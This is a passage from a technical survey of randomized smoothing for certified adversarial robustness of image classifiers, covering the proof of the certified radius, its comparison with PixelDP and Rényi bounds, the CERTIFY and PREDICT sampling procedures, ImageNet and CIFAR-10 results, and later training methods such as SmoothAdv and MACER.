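**The likelihood ratio.** For a noisy image z, let t be the distance from x to z measured along the line from x toward x′. It is negative if z lies on the far side of x. Dividing the density of the noise around x′ by the density of the noise around x gives

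ratio(z) = exp((tD − D²/2)/σ²).

All other directions cancel out, so the ratio depends only on t, and the radius does not depend on the number of pixels. The ratio increases with t and equals 1 at t = D/2, halfway between the two images.

A worst-case classifier returns A on a region that contains a share p_A of the noise around x and as little as possible of the noise around x′. The likelihood ratio at a point is the amount of probability around x′ per unit of probability around x, so the region should contain the points where this ratio is lowest. By the Neyman-Pearson lemma, it consists of all points with a ratio below some threshold λ.

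To prove this, let S be the region where the ratio is at most λ, with λ chosen so that S has probability p_A around x. Let T be any other region with probability at least p_A around x. The part of T outside S then has at least as much probability around x as the part of S outside T. Moving from x to x′ multiplies the probability of the first part by at least λ, because the ratio there is above λ, and that of the second by at most λ, because the ratio there is at most λ. So T has at least as much probability around x′ as S does.

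Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson published this result in 1933 as a theorem about statistical tests. The most reliable way to decide which of two distributions produced an observation, for a given rate of false alarms, is to set a threshold on the likelihood ratio.

Since the ratio rises with t, the region S is a half-space containing every point with t below some cutoff. Its boundary is flat and perpendicular to the direction of the attack. Around x, t has a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ, so the cutoff that gives S probability p_A is t = σΦ⁻¹(p_A). The worst-case classifier returns A inside S and another class outside it.

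**The radius.** Around x′, the coordinate t has mean D instead of 0. The probability of S is then Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − D/σ), and therefore

P(f gives A around x′) ≥ Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − D/σ).

For the runner-up, the worst case is the mirror image. The classifier gives B on the half-space at the far end, where moving to x′ adds the most probability:

P(f gives B around x′) ≤ Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_B) + D/σ).

No other rival starts with more than p_B, so this limit covers all of them. Because Φ is an increasing function, A stays ahead as long as

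Φ⁻¹(p_A) − D/σ > Φ⁻¹(p_B) + D/σ,

and solving for D gives D < R.

In the example with p_A = 0.9 and σ = 0.5, the worst-case boundary lies 0.64 from x. An attacker who moves the image by 0.3 can't reduce the share of A below 75%. The share can fall to 50% only if the image moves by at least 0.64, which is the certified radius.

### No proof can give a larger radius

The second theorem of Cohen and colleagues shows that R is the largest radius that can be certified from p_A and p_B alone. For every x′ farther than R from x, some base classifier has exactly these probabilities around x, but its smoothed version does not return A at x′.

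The proof of the first theorem contains this classifier. It returns A on the near half-space, B on the far one, and other classes in between, none with probability above p_B. Around x, the two half-spaces have probabilities p_A and p_B by construction. Around x′, their probabilities equal the bounds in the two inequalities above, because this classifier is the worst case. When D exceeds R, B is more likely than A around x′.

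This construction requires p_A + p_B ≤ 1, since otherwise the half-spaces would overlap. The condition does not weaken the result, because the probabilities of two different classes cannot sum to more than 1. If their bounds do, one can lower the bound on p_B to 1 − p_A and get a larger radius.

The theorem also rules out certifying any region that contains the ball and extends beyond it, because each point outside the ball has its own counterexample. The ℓ2 norm therefore follows from the use of Gaussian noise, since the set of perturbations that one can certify from p_A and p_B is an ℓ2 ball.

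The counterexample depends on x′, because an attack in another direction requires a different half-space and therefore a different classifier. A real network is a single function, so it cannot be the worst case in every direction at once, and its smoothed version can be robust well beyond R. Proving that requires more information about f than two probabilities, and several later certificates collect it.

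### Linear classifiers reach the bound

The worst case occurs for a two-class linear classifier, which computes a weighted sum w·x + b and predicts the class from the sign. Its boundary is flat and lies at distance |w·x + b|/‖w‖₂ from x, so certifying it doesn't require smoothing. Cohen and colleagues use this classifier as a test case.

Smoothing does not change the answers of such a classifier, because the noise is symmetric and more than half of it always falls on the side of the boundary where x lies. The share on that side is p_A = Φ(distance/σ), so the theorem's radius, R = σΦ⁻¹(p_A), equals the distance. For a point 0.8 from the boundary, p_A is 0.945 with σ = 0.5 and 0.655 with σ = 2. R is 0.8 for both values of σ, and an adversarial example lies just outside the certified ball.

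### A second proof from Lipschitz constants

A few months later, two groups found a shorter proof of the same formula. Cohen and colleagues credit it to Levine, Singla and Feizi, and to Salman, Yang and colleagues in *Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers* (2019). It treats the smoothed classifier as a function with a limited slope, so the proof is related to the Lipschitz bounds that had failed on large networks.

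Let h be any function of the image with values between 0 and 1, and let ĥ(x) be its average over Gaussian noise around x. For example, if h equals 1 where f gives class A and 0 elsewhere, then ĥ(x) is p_A. The central result is that Φ⁻¹(ĥ(x)) has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1/σ for every such h.

The proof by Salman and colleagues takes σ = 1 and computes the slope of ĥ in an arbitrary direction u. The slope equals the average of h(x + z) · (z·u) over the noise z, so h contributes more to it at points further along u. If ĥ(x) = p, the average of h(x + z) must be p. Under this constraint, the slope is largest when h is 1 at the points furthest along u, which again form a half-space, and 0 elsewhere. The largest possible slope is φ(Φ⁻¹(p)), where φ is the height of the standard bell curve. Applying Φ⁻¹ divides the slope by this number, so the slope of Φ⁻¹(ĥ) is at most 1. For general σ,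 distances scale by σ and the limit becomes 1/σ.

On the scale of Φ⁻¹, the score of A can fall and the score of B can rise by at most D/σ each. The scores therefore cannot meet until D reaches (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)), which is the radius. In the example, the scores start at 1.28 and −1.28, and each can move by at most 2 per unit of distance. The gap of 2.56 can therefore shrink by at most 4 per unit, which gives a radius of 0.64.

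The divisor here is 2L because smoothing limits each score separately, so two scores can move toward each other at rate L each. The ordinary Lipschitz certificate, which the tutorial *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) also uses, divides by √2·L because it assumes a limit L on the combined rate of change of all the scores.

The change of scale makes the radius exact. Salman and colleagues also bound the slope of ĥ directly, by √(2/π)/σ, which gives a radius of at most 0.63σ even if A wins every vote. Using the fact that h is never negative halves the slope bound and doubles this limit, but the limit remains finite. A single constant must cover p = 0.5, where the slope can be steepest. A class that already has 99.9% of the votes can lose them only slowly at first, and Φ⁻¹ accounts for this by stretching the scale near 0 and 1.

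Unlike a product of layer constants, the constant 1/σ does not depend on the network's weights. But f has to recognize images under heavy noise for p_A to be large.

### The three bounds on the same votes

Cohen and colleagues restate the PixelDP bound for a classifier that votes on noisy images, which makes it comparable with the other two. They solve PixelDP's robustness condition for δ and insert the result into the formula for the Gaussian mechanism:

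R = sup over 0 < ε ≤ 1 of σε/√(2 ln(1.25/δ)), where δ = (p_A − e^(2ε)p_B)/(1 + e^ε),

and only values of ε for which δ is positive count. For p_A = 0.9, p_B = 0.1 and σ = 0.5, the best choice is ε ≈ 0.94, for which δ ≈ 0.069 and R ≈ 0.20.

The following table shows the radius each formula gives for σ = 0.5 and two classes. The radii are proportional to σ, so they double at σ = 1.

| p_A | PixelDP bound | Rényi bound | Exact radius |
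| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.6 | 0.03 | 0.10 | 0.13 |
| 0.9 | 0.20 | 0.52 | 0.64 |
| 0.99 | 0.28 | 0.95 | 1.16 |
| 0.999 | 0.28 | 1.29 | 1.55 |

The Rényi bound is 80% to 83% of the exact radius in every row. The PixelDP bound is 30% of it at p_A = 0.9 and less than 20% at p_A = 0.999, because it hardly grows once p_A is already high.

PixelDP's ceiling of about 0.57σ follows from the formula above. As p_A approaches 1 and p_B approaches 0, δ approaches 1/(1 + e^ε), and the radius becomes σε/√(2 ln(1.25(1 + e^ε))). This increases with ε, reaching σ/√(2 ln 4.65) at the upper limit of ε = 1. With a single rival class, the exact formula gives a larger radius when p_A is about 72% than PixelDP's formula gives for a unanimous vote.

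The Rényi bound is about a fifth smaller than the exact radius because of the data-processing step. At the exact radius in the example, D = 0.64, the two distributions of noisy images have a divergence of 1.23 at order 1.5. Even the worst-case classifier reduces each noisy image to a label, which removes about a third of that divergence and leaves the 0.80 needed to turn a 90–10 vote into a tie. The bound doesn't account for this loss, so it stops at the smaller distance where the divergence between the images is 0.80.

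### Where PixelDP lost its radius

Lyu and colleagues later derived the exact radius from differential privacy as well, using a formulation of privacy in terms of hypothesis tests.

Dong, Roth and Su (2019), in *Gaussian Differential Privacy*, describe privacy as a guessing game. An observer sees one output of a randomized algorithm and has to decide whether the input was x or x′. The observer can err by guessing x′ when the input was x, which is a false alarm, or by guessing x when it was x′, which is a miss. The trade-off function T(a) is the lowest miss rate that any observer can achieve with a false alarm rate of at most a. The higher this curve, the better the privacy. For Gaussian noise around two points at distance D, the curve is

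T(a) = Φ(Φ⁻¹(1 − a) − D/σ).

The Neyman-Pearson lemma supplies the best guessing strategy, as *Three Variants of Differential Privacy* (2020) also notes for this curve.

Such an observer can use the classifier f, guessing x′ whenever f outputs any class other than A. Its false alarm rate is then 1 − p_A, and its miss rate is the probability that f outputs A around x′. No observer's miss rate can fall below the curve T, so this probability is at least T(1 − p_A) = Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − D/σ), which is the inequality for class A in Cohen et al.'s proof. Guessing x′ whenever f outputs B gives the inequality for B, and the exact radius follows as before.

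PixelDP lost most of its radius by describing the Gaussian noise with a pair (ε, δ) from a textbook formula. Each valid pair corresponds to two straight lines that lie on or below the trade-off curve. Dong and colleagues show that all the pairs together are equivalent to the curve if one uses the smallest valid δ for every ε:

δ(ε) = Φ(−ε/μ + μ/2) − e^ε · Φ(−ε/μ − μ/2), where μ = D/σ.

Keeping only some of the pairs loses information in general, and the textbook formula does not give the smallest δ for a given ε. With D = 0.64 and σ = 0.5 as before, the exact δ for ε = 0.82 is 0.27. The textbook formula gives 1.02, which is useless as a bound because no probability exceeds 1.

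Replacing the textbook formula with the exact δ(ε), while keeping PixelDP's robustness condition, raises the radius in the example from 0.20 to 0.52, with the best result at ε = 0. The textbook formula therefore accounts for nearly three quarters of the shortfall.

The rest comes from how PixelDP applies the privacy inequality to the top class. It uses the event that f gives A, which has a probability of 0.9. The inequality can also be applied to the event that f does not give A, which has a probability of 0.1. With ε = 0.82 and δ = 0.27, the probability of this second event around x′ is at most e^0.82 · 0.1 + 0.27 = 0.50. Class A therefore keeps at least half the votes at a distance of 0.64, which is the exact radius. A single pair (ε, δ) is enough if one computes it exactly, matches it to the vote and applies it to the second event.

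Privacy researchers had little reason to optimize the formula for this purpose. They usually want a very small δ, whereas the pair in the example has δ = 0.27. Dong and colleagues call μ = 0.5 reasonably private and μ = 3 basically non-private. In a certificate, μ is the radius divided by σ, and a vote of 99.9% gives a radius of 3.09σ. At that distance, an observer who sees the noisy image can usually tell whether it came from x or x′, but any classifier with a 99.9% vote around x must still have the same majority class around x′.

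### Other noise and other norms

In a later version of their paper, Li and colleagues accept that the newer bound improves on theirs but argue that its proof is hard to extend to other norms, because it relies on noise that is the same in every direction. Their own argument also works for Laplace noise. With scale b, it gives an ℓ1 radius of −b · ln(1 − p_A + p_B), which is exact for two classes.

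The objection applies more to the particular proof than to the idea of searching for a worst-case classifier. In *Black-Box Certification with Randomized Smoothing*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2020) treat the search as an optimization problem over all functions with values between 0 and 1. They use a Lagrange multiplier λ to require the function's average around x to match the observed one. Each λ gives a lower bound on the average around x′ that is linear in p_A, and the best λ gives the tight bound. This method yields Cohen et al.'s radius for Gaussian noise and the exact two-class radius for Laplace noise. The multiplier is the threshold on the likelihood ratio in the Neyman-Pearson lemma, and the linear bounds are the straight lines under the trade-off curve.

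Rényi divergence remains useful where the likelihood ratio is too complicated to work with. *A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences* (Rose and Oprea, 2026) certifies predictions against attackers who tamper with the training data as well as the test image. The defence trains on random subsets of the data and adds noise to each example, so the resulting distribution is a mixture with an enormous number of components. Rose and Oprea point out that tight certificates correspond to hockey-stick divergences, the family that includes δ(ε). Rényi divergences are easier to combine across many independent sources of noise because they add up.

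## 2019: sampling turns the theorem into ImageNet results

The exact radius depends on p_A, the probability that the base classifier f returns the top class under noise. Nobody can compute this probability for a neural network, so Cohen and colleagues estimate it by running f on 100,000 noisy copies of each image. Their paper, presented at the International Conference on Machine Learning in June 2019, describes CERTIFY, which returns a class and a certified radius, and PREDICT, which returns only a class but takes much less computation. Using CERTIFY on an ordinary ImageNet network they had trained on noisy images, they reached a certified accuracy of 49% at an ℓ2 radius of 0.5.

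### Why p_A has to be estimated

The probability p_A is the share of the noise around x that falls where f returns class A. Computing it exactly would require integrating the noise density over that region, which has no simple description because its boundary depends on all the network's weights. For a 224 × 224 colour image, the region lies in a space of 150,528 dimensions, where a grid with only two points per dimension would have 2¹⁵⁰⁵²⁸ points. According to *RRISE* (2026), a proposal for inferring the radius with a surrogate model, sampling is still the standard approach, and each new input needs its own estimate from scratch.

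Sampling can estimate p_A without working out the shape of the region where the network predicts class A. Each noisy copy of the image is like a flip of a biased coin, with probability p_A of being assigned class A. After n draws, the typical error of the estimate is √(p_A(1 − p_A)/n), whatever the dimension of the image. For p_A = 0.9 and 100,000 draws, the error is just under 0.001.

The estimate can still be too high, which would make the radius too large. But the theorem also holds with a lower bound in place of p_A, so it is enough to find a number that is very unlikely to exceed p_A.

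### CERTIFY

CERTIFY has four steps. The numbers are those of the main experiments.

1. Run f on 100 noisy copies of the image and take the most frequent class as a guess for A.
2. Run f on 100,000 fresh noisy copies and count how many of them get that class. Call the count k.
3. From k, compute a number q that lies at or below the true probability of that class, except with a failure probability of α = 0.001.
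4. If q is above 1/2, return the class and the radius σΦ⁻¹(q). Otherwise abstain.

The guess needs its own draws because the class with the most votes often leads partly by chance, and a bound computed from the same votes would be too high. A hundred draws are usually enough, since f tends to return the same class on most of them. If the guess is not the most probable class, its probability is at most 1/2, so q exceeds 1/2 with probability at most α, and otherwise CERTIFY abstains.

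For step 3, Cohen and colleagues use the Clopper-Pearson interval, a 1934 method that Lecuyer and colleagues had also used. Voráček (2024), in *Treatment of Statistical Estimation Problems in Randomized Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness*, defines the bound as the smallest p for which a count of k or more has a probability above α. The bound can exceed p_A only when k is so high that, given the true p_A, a count of k or more has a probability of at most α. All the counts that high have a combined probability of at most α, so the bound exceeds p_A with a probability of at most α. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) writes the bound as the α-quantile of a Beta distribution with parameters k and n − k + 1, which can be computed with one library call.

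Suppose σ = 0.5 and "tabby cat" is the most common label in the first 100 draws, then appears in 90,000 of the next 100,000. The lower bound on p_A is q = 0.897. Since Φ⁻¹(0.897) ≈ 1.265, the certified radius is 0.632. If we knew p_A was exactly 0.9, the radius would be 0.641, so sampling reduces it by about 1%. With 900 of 1,000 draws instead, q would fall to 0.867 and the radius to 0.56.

Requiring more certainty reduces the certified radius only slightly. With 90,000 votes out of 100,000 and a failure probability α of one in a million, the radius would still be 0.628. Certified accuracy in the ImageNet experiments also hardly depended on α.

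CERTIFY sets p_B to 1 − p_A rather than estimating it. This is the worst case, in which a single other class gets all the remaining probability. Cohen and colleagues observed that the remaining votes mostly go to one runner-up. When they are more spread out, CERTIFY gives a smaller radius than the theorem allows, and as *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* (2025) notes, it certifies nothing once p_A is at or below 1/2. If the top class has 45% of the votes and no other class has more than 10%, the theorem gives a radius of 0.58σ, but CERTIFY abstains. This matters more for ImageNet, with 1,000 classes, than for data with few classes.

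### PREDICT

Classifying an image without certifying it only requires finding the winner of the vote. PREDICT draws n noisy copies, takes the two most frequent classes and tests whether their counts are consistent with a fair coin. It returns the leading class if the two-sided p-value is at most α and abstains otherwise. It returns a class other than g's with probability at most α, by a result of Hung and Fithian on identifying the most likely of several categories.

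If only two classes receive votes, PREDICT needs a split of at least 67 to 33 to return a class with 100 draws and α = 0.001. With 10,000 draws, about 5,165 to 4,835 is enough. The table shows PREDICT's results on ImageNet with σ = 0.25.

| Draws | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 65% | 23% | 12% |
| 1,000 | 68% | 28% | 4% |
| 10,000 | 69% | 30% | 1% |

Almost all the wrong answers are on images that the smoothed classifier g itself misclassifies, so more draws can't correct them. Going from 100 to 10,000 draws cuts abstentions by 11 percentage points but increases correct answers by only 4 points. A prediction from 100 draws took 0.15 seconds.

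An attacker can exploit the abstentions. A perturbation just inside the certified radius may bring the vote close to a tie. Class A still wins, but PREDICT needs many draws to establish this and will often abstain. Cohen and colleagues suggest certifying a margin instead. By the inequality in their proof, class A keeps at least a share s of the vote within a distance of σ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(s)).

### The ceiling on the radius

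According to the theorem, the radius grows without limit as p_A approaches 1. A finite sample can't show that p_A is 1, however. If all n draws give class A, the true probability might be slightly lower, because a class with probability p wins every draw with probability pⁿ. The Clopper-Pearson bound is the value at which this probability equals α, so q = α^(1/n), and the largest radius that CERTIFY can return is

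R = σΦ⁻¹(α^(1/n)).

For α = 0.001 and n = 100,000, q is 0.99993 and the ceiling on the certified radius is 3.81σ. Raising this ceiling takes very many draws. The next table gives the number of unanimous votes needed for each radius at α = 0.001.

| Radius | Unanimous draws needed |
| --- | --- |
| 1σ | 40 |
| 2σ | 300 |
| 3σ | 5,100 |
| 4σ | 218,000 |
| 5σ | 24 million |

At the speed of the ImageNet experiments, a radius of 5σ would take more than seven hours for one image.

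Because of the ceiling, every certified accuracy curve in the paper declines gradually as the radius grows and then drops straight to zero. The drop occurs where many images with unanimous or nearly unanimous votes reach their largest possible radius. The classifier may well be robust at larger radii, but this method can't prove it with 100,000 draws.

Voráček shows that the Clopper-Pearson bound is also slightly wasteful, especially near the ceiling. The n + 1 possible counts give only n + 1 possible bounds, so the true failure rate is below α for most values of p_A, and zero for any p_A above α^(1/n). Voráček's alternative draws one extra random number to interpolate between neighbouring bounds, which brings the failure rate to exactly α. The gain is usually small. For a unanimous vote, the median radius is 3.84σ, compared with 3.81σ for the standard bound. Later methods save far more by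 adapting the number of draws to the image.

### Training with Gaussian noise

A large radius requires an f that classifies images correctly under heavy noise, which an ordinary network usually does not. In high dimensions, a Gaussian noise vector is almost never close to zero, so a noisy copy almost never resembles a clean photograph. A network trained only on clean photographs is therefore unprepared for the inputs it gets from CERTIFY. Its votes scatter across classes or go to a wrong one, which explains why Lecuyer and colleagues also had to train with noise.

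Cohen and colleagues follow them in adding fresh Gaussian noise to every training image, at the same level σ that the smoothed classifier will use. Training is otherwise standard. They also give a reason to expect it to work. Ideally, training would maximize the sum over all training images of

log P(f(x + z) = c),

where z is the noise and c the correct class. This quantity is hard to optimize because f's answer jumps from one class to another. One can replace the jump with the network's softmax score s_c, a smooth number between 0 and 1, and maximize log E[s_c(x + z)] instead. The logarithm is concave, so by Jensen's inequality

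log E[s_c(x + z)] ≥ E[log s_c(x + z)].

The right-hand side is the negative of the usual training loss on noisy images, so minimizing that loss raises a lower bound on an approximation of the goal.

The network should be trained with the same noise level used at prediction time. With σ = 0.50 at prediction time, training with more or less noise lowered certified accuracy on both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, and too little noise seemed to lower it more than too much. The training loss also depends on the average score and not on the radius, so Cohen and colleagues suspected that a better objective existed, and several groups found one from 2019 on.

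### ImageNet

The ImageNet base classifier was ResNet-50, a widely used 50-layer network. Training took about three days on four graphics cards. Cohen and colleagues then ran CERTIFY at three noise levels on 500 validation images, taking every 100th image in the set. The first column of percentages shows clean accuracy, and the others show certified accuracy at each radius.

| σ | Ceiling | Clean | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 2.5 | 3.0 |
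| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.25 | 0.95 | 67% | 49% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.50 | 1.91 | 57% | 46% | 37% | 29% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 1.00 | 3.81 | 44% | 38% | 33% | 26% | 19% | 15% | 12% |

The paper's headline figures are the best certified accuracies at each radius: 49% at 0.5, 37% at 1.0, 19% at 2.0 and 12% at 3.0. No single network achieves all four. Certifying at radius 2.0 requires σ = 1.00, which lowers clean accuracy to 44% and certified accuracy at radius 0.5 to 38%.

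The summary table in the paper's body lists the 19% at radius 2.0 under the network with σ = 0.50 and 57% clean accuracy. This must be an error, since that network cannot certify a radius above 1.91. The appendix gives the figure for σ = 1.00, and Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022), in *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, also list the 19% with a clean accuracy of 44%.

These percentages are approximate because each certificate has up to a 0.1% chance of being wrong, which amounts to at most half a wrong certificate, on average, in 500 images. Cohen and colleagues derive a correction that turns the observed share into a lower bound on the true one. At 99.9% confidence, it reduces the 49% to 48.0%. The size of the test sample matters more, because with 500 images the standard error of a figure near 50% is about 2 percentage points. A one-point difference between two methods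 therefore means little.

CERTIFY took 110 seconds per image on one graphics card, or about 15 hours for the 500 images at each noise level. The full validation set of 50,000 images would have taken 64 days.

### CIFAR-10

On CIFAR-10, the base classifier was a 110-layer residual network. CERTIFY took 15 seconds per image, which was fast enough for the full test set of 10,000 images.

| σ | Clean | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1.0 | 1.25 | 1.5 |
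| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.12 | 83% | 60% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.25 | 77% | 61% | 42% | 25% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.50 | 66% | 55% | 43% | 32% | 22% | 14% | 8% |
| 1.00 | 47% | 41% | 34% | 28% | 22% | 17% | 14% |

Heavy noise reduces accuracy more on CIFAR-10 than on ImageNet. With σ = 1.00, the CIFAR-10 network gets 47% of images right when choosing among ten classes, while the ImageNet network gets 44% right among 1,000. The main reason is probably that CIFAR-10 images are only 32 pixels wide, and noise that leaves a large photograph recognizable can make a small one unrecognizable.

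Cohen and colleagues make this precise with a construction. They start with a smoothed classifier for small images and build one for images twice as wide and twice as high by averaging each 2 × 2 block of pixels before classifying. Averaging four independent noise values halves their standard deviation, so the new classifier can use twice the noise, get the same votes and certify twice the radius. Part of this gain is only a change of units, because copying each pixel of a perturbation to the small image into a 2 × 2 block also doubles its ℓ2 norm. Still, the construction shows that the fixed radius in the theorem does not put large images at a disadvantage, as long as σ grows with the resolution.

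### Comparison with PixelDP

On ImageNet at radius 0.5, Carlini and colleagues list PixelDP with a certified accuracy of 16% and a clean accuracy of 33%, compared with 49% and 67% for Cohen et al.'s method. On CIFAR-10, they list PixelDP's certified accuracy as 22% at radius 0.25 and 2% at radius 0.5, compared with 61% and 43% for Cohen et al.'s best networks.

The looser bound accounts for much of this difference. PixelDP can certify a radius of at most about 0.57σ, so a radius of 0.5 requires σ of at least 0.88, and any network loses much of its accuracy at that noise level. The exact formula can certify the same radius with σ = 0.25. But the networks also differ in architecture, in where the noise is added and in the number of noise samples, so the gap doesn't measure the effect of the bound alone. To isolate that effect, Cohen and colleagues applied the PixelDP, Rényi and exact formulas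 to the same smoothed ImageNet network with σ = 0.25. The exact formula gave the highest certified accuracy, and PixelDP's formula couldn't certify any radius above 0.14.

### Comparison with deterministic methods

The strongest competing method on CIFAR-10 came from Wong, Schmidt, Metzen and Kolter, who in 2018 had extended Wong and Kolter's convex relaxation to larger networks. Their largest public model was a small residual network, released in three versions trained for different ℓ2 radii. The released code checks only one radius at a time, so Cohen and colleagues used binary search to find the largest radius it would certify for each test image.

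They compared these networks with two smoothed classifiers. The one with a 110-layer base classifier had substantially higher certified accuracy than every version of the rival networks at every radius. Because its size alone might explain that result, the other smoothed classifier used the same small architecture as the rival networks. It still had higher certified accuracy at all but the smallest radii. Cohen and colleagues attribute this to the rival networks' training, which restricts them so heavily that many of their filters and weights become exactly zero. Training with noise leaves a network free to use all its weights.

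The radii in this comparison are on a different scale from those in the table above. The rival networks take images whose colour values have been shifted and divided by 0.225, so Cohen and colleagues added the noise after this step. Their σ of 0.6 corresponds to 0.135 on the original 0-to-1 scale. The guarantees also differ, because a certificate from the convex relaxation holds with certainty, while one from CERTIFY can fail with a probability of 0.1%.

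Smoothing also beat a Lipschitz approach on the SVHN house-number dataset and a layer-by-layer bounding method on CIFAR-10. These results are weaker evidence because the smoothed networks were larger than the ones they were compared with, and because the bounding method was tested on an ordinary network not trained for robustness.

### Attacks beyond the certified radius

To find out how far a real network stays robust beyond its certified radius, Cohen and colleagues attacked the σ = 0.25 ImageNet classifier. They took images that it classified correctly and certified to some radius R, with α = 0.01, and searched for adversarial examples beyond R. The attack took 20 gradient steps and averaged the gradient over 1,000 noise draws at each step. It found adversarial examples within 1.5R for 17% of the images and within 2R for 53%.

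So for at least half the images, the certificate covers more than half the distance to the nearest adversarial example. The true share may be higher, since the attack was fairly simple. It increased the network's average loss under noise, which is related to changing the majority vote but not the same. For the other 47%, the experiment doesn't show whether the classifier is robust or the attack was too weak.

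The gap can be arbitrarily large in principle. Suppose f returns class B on an interval centred on x that contains slightly less than half of the noise, and class A everywhere else. At x, A wins by a small margin and the certified radius is close to zero. But wherever the image moves, less of the noise falls inside the interval, so A's share grows and g returns A everywhere. The two vote shares at x would be the same for a linear classifier whose boundary lies right next to x, so they can't be used to tell the two classifiers apart.

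### Why smoothing took the lead

Verifiers at the time assumed a particular architecture, such as a plain stack of layers with ReLUs, or needed extensive changes for each new one. CERTIFY calls the network as a black box, so it could immediately use any progress in image recognition. In the comparison on the small CIFAR-10 network, smoothing did better at most radii even without a larger architecture, because it did not force the network into a form that a verifier could analyze.

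The method was also easy to adopt. Training requires one extra step, adding noise to the images, and CERTIFY is a loop over noisy copies plus a standard statistical function.

Cohen and colleagues knew of no certified defence other than smoothing that had worked on full-size ImageNet images. Wong and Kolter had expected that their own approach would need other bounds, random projections or narrow bottleneck layers to scale to ImageNet. Cohen and colleagues describe smoothing as a way to reduce robust classification, an unsolved problem, to classifying noisy images, which is comparatively well understood. Better performance on noisy images directly gives larger certified radii, with no new proof.

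## 2019 to 2022: training the base classifier for a larger radius

Cohen and colleagues' formula gives the largest radius that p_A allows, so a larger certified radius at a fixed noise level σ requires a higher p_A. With σ = 0.5, raising p_A from 0.90 to 0.99 increases the radius from 0.64 to 1.16. Reaching 1.16 with p_A still at 0.90 would require raising σ to about 0.91, but the added noise would make the images harder to recognize and so lower p_A.

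Plain training on noisy images treats every noisy copy as a separate example. It does nothing specific to make the copies of one image agree, and the radius depends on that agreement. Between 2019 and 2022, several groups changed the training objective or the base classifier to raise p_A. They left CERTIFY unchanged, and its guarantee does not depend on how f was trained, so their certificates are as valid as those of Cohen et al.

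### Training on attacked images

The first of these methods was SmoothAdv, which Salman and colleagues published in 2019 together with their shorter proof of the radius. It adapts adversarial training, in which a network learns from images that an attack has just altered. SmoothAdv attacks the smoothed classifier instead of f. Let s_c(x + z) be the softmax score that f gives the correct class c on a copy of x with noise z. The attack looks for the image x′ within a chosen distance of x that maximizes

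−log E[s_c(x′ + z)].

Cohen and colleagues' attack had maximized E[−log s_c(x′ + z)], with the logarithm inside the average. Moving the logarithm outside can favour a very different perturbation. Suppose the attacker has 100 noisy copies and can lower the correct class's score on one of them, either from 0.01 to 0.0001 or from 0.6 to 0.4. The first change raises the average loss about eleven times as much as the second, but that copy was already misclassified. The second lowers the average score about twenty times as much as the first and may cause a new misclassification. Salman and colleagues therefore maximized −log E[s_c(x′ + z)] instead.

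Each training step works as follows:

1. Draw m noise vectors for each image.
2. Average the correct class's score over the m noisy copies, and move the image a short way along the gradient that lowers this average.
3. Repeat for a few steps with the same noise vectors, staying within the allowed distance.
4. Add the same noise vectors to the altered image and train f to give these copies the correct label.

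This raises p_A at the original image, probably because the noise around x′ overlaps with the noise around x but puts more weight on the side where f makes mistakes. The method is a heuristic, and the guarantee comes entirely from running CERTIFY afterwards. Ordinary adversarial training of f, with or without added noise, gave noticeably lower certified accuracy.

Using more noise draws, up to about 128, makes the attack stronger, and networks trained with more draws tended to have higher certified accuracy on CIFAR-10. But on ImageNet, Salman and colleagues used a single draw and one or two attack steps. With one draw, the two formulas above give the same gradient, so the position of the logarithm cannot explain the ImageNet gains.

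For CIFAR-10 networks with σ = 0.5 and a two-step attack, raising the attack's allowed distance from 0.25 to 2.0 lifted certified accuracy at radius 1.5 from 15% to 26% but cut clean accuracy from 64% to 47%. Extra data, either from pretraining on a downsampled ImageNet or from adding 500,000 unlabelled images with machine-generated labels, raised the best CIFAR-10 certified accuracy at radius 0.5 from 58% to 62% or 63% but made almost no difference beyond radius 1.0.

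SmoothAdv also did well against ℓ∞ perturbations on CIFAR-10, where an ℓ2 radius of 0.435 covers every perturbation that changes each value by at most two grey levels. One SmoothAdv network certified this radius for 68.2% of test images, against 63.8% for the best earlier method compared. Converting from ℓ2 to ℓ∞ shrinks the radius less here than on ImageNet because CIFAR-10 images have only 3,072 values.

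### Maximizing the radius directly

SmoothAdv is slow because each attack step needs another forward and backward pass through the network. *MACER* (Zhai, Dan and colleagues, 2020) dropped the attack and put the certified radius into the training loss.

Counted votes give no gradient to follow, so MACER replaces them with softmax scores, as plain training does, and averages the scores over k noisy copies. The radius formula remains valid for a classifier that picks the class with the highest average score, because the Lipschitz result of Salman and colleagues covers any function with values between 0 and 1. Writing ŝ_c for the correct class's average score and ŝ_B for the best rival's, the loss for one image is

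−log ŝ_c + (λσ/2) · max(γ − ξ, 0), where ξ = Φ⁻¹(ŝ_c) − Φ⁻¹(ŝ_B).

The first term rewards correct answers. The second applies only to images that the averaged scores already classify correctly, and it shrinks as their radius, σξ/2, grows. Increasing λ, the weight that balances the two terms, lowers clean accuracy but raises certified accuracy at large radii.

The cutoff γ keeps training stable. Without it, the gradient would explode for images with scores very close to 0 or 1, where the slope of Φ⁻¹ grows without limit. The experiments use γ = 8, which makes the second term zero once the radius reaches 4σ, just above 3.81σ, the largest radius CERTIFY can return.

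Average scores can differ greatly from vote shares. If f gives the correct class a score of 0.6 and a single rival 0.4 on every noisy copy, the correct class gets every vote, but the radius computed from the scores is only 0.25σ. MACER reduces this mismatch by multiplying the network's raw outputs by 16 before the softmax in the second term, which raises the 0.6 to 0.998 and the radius to about 3σ.

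Zhai and colleagues' method took 118 hours to train an ImageNet network with σ = 0.25 on four graphics cards. On the same machine, SmoothAdv took 193 hours and plain training with noise took 54.

### Penalizing disagreement between noisy copies

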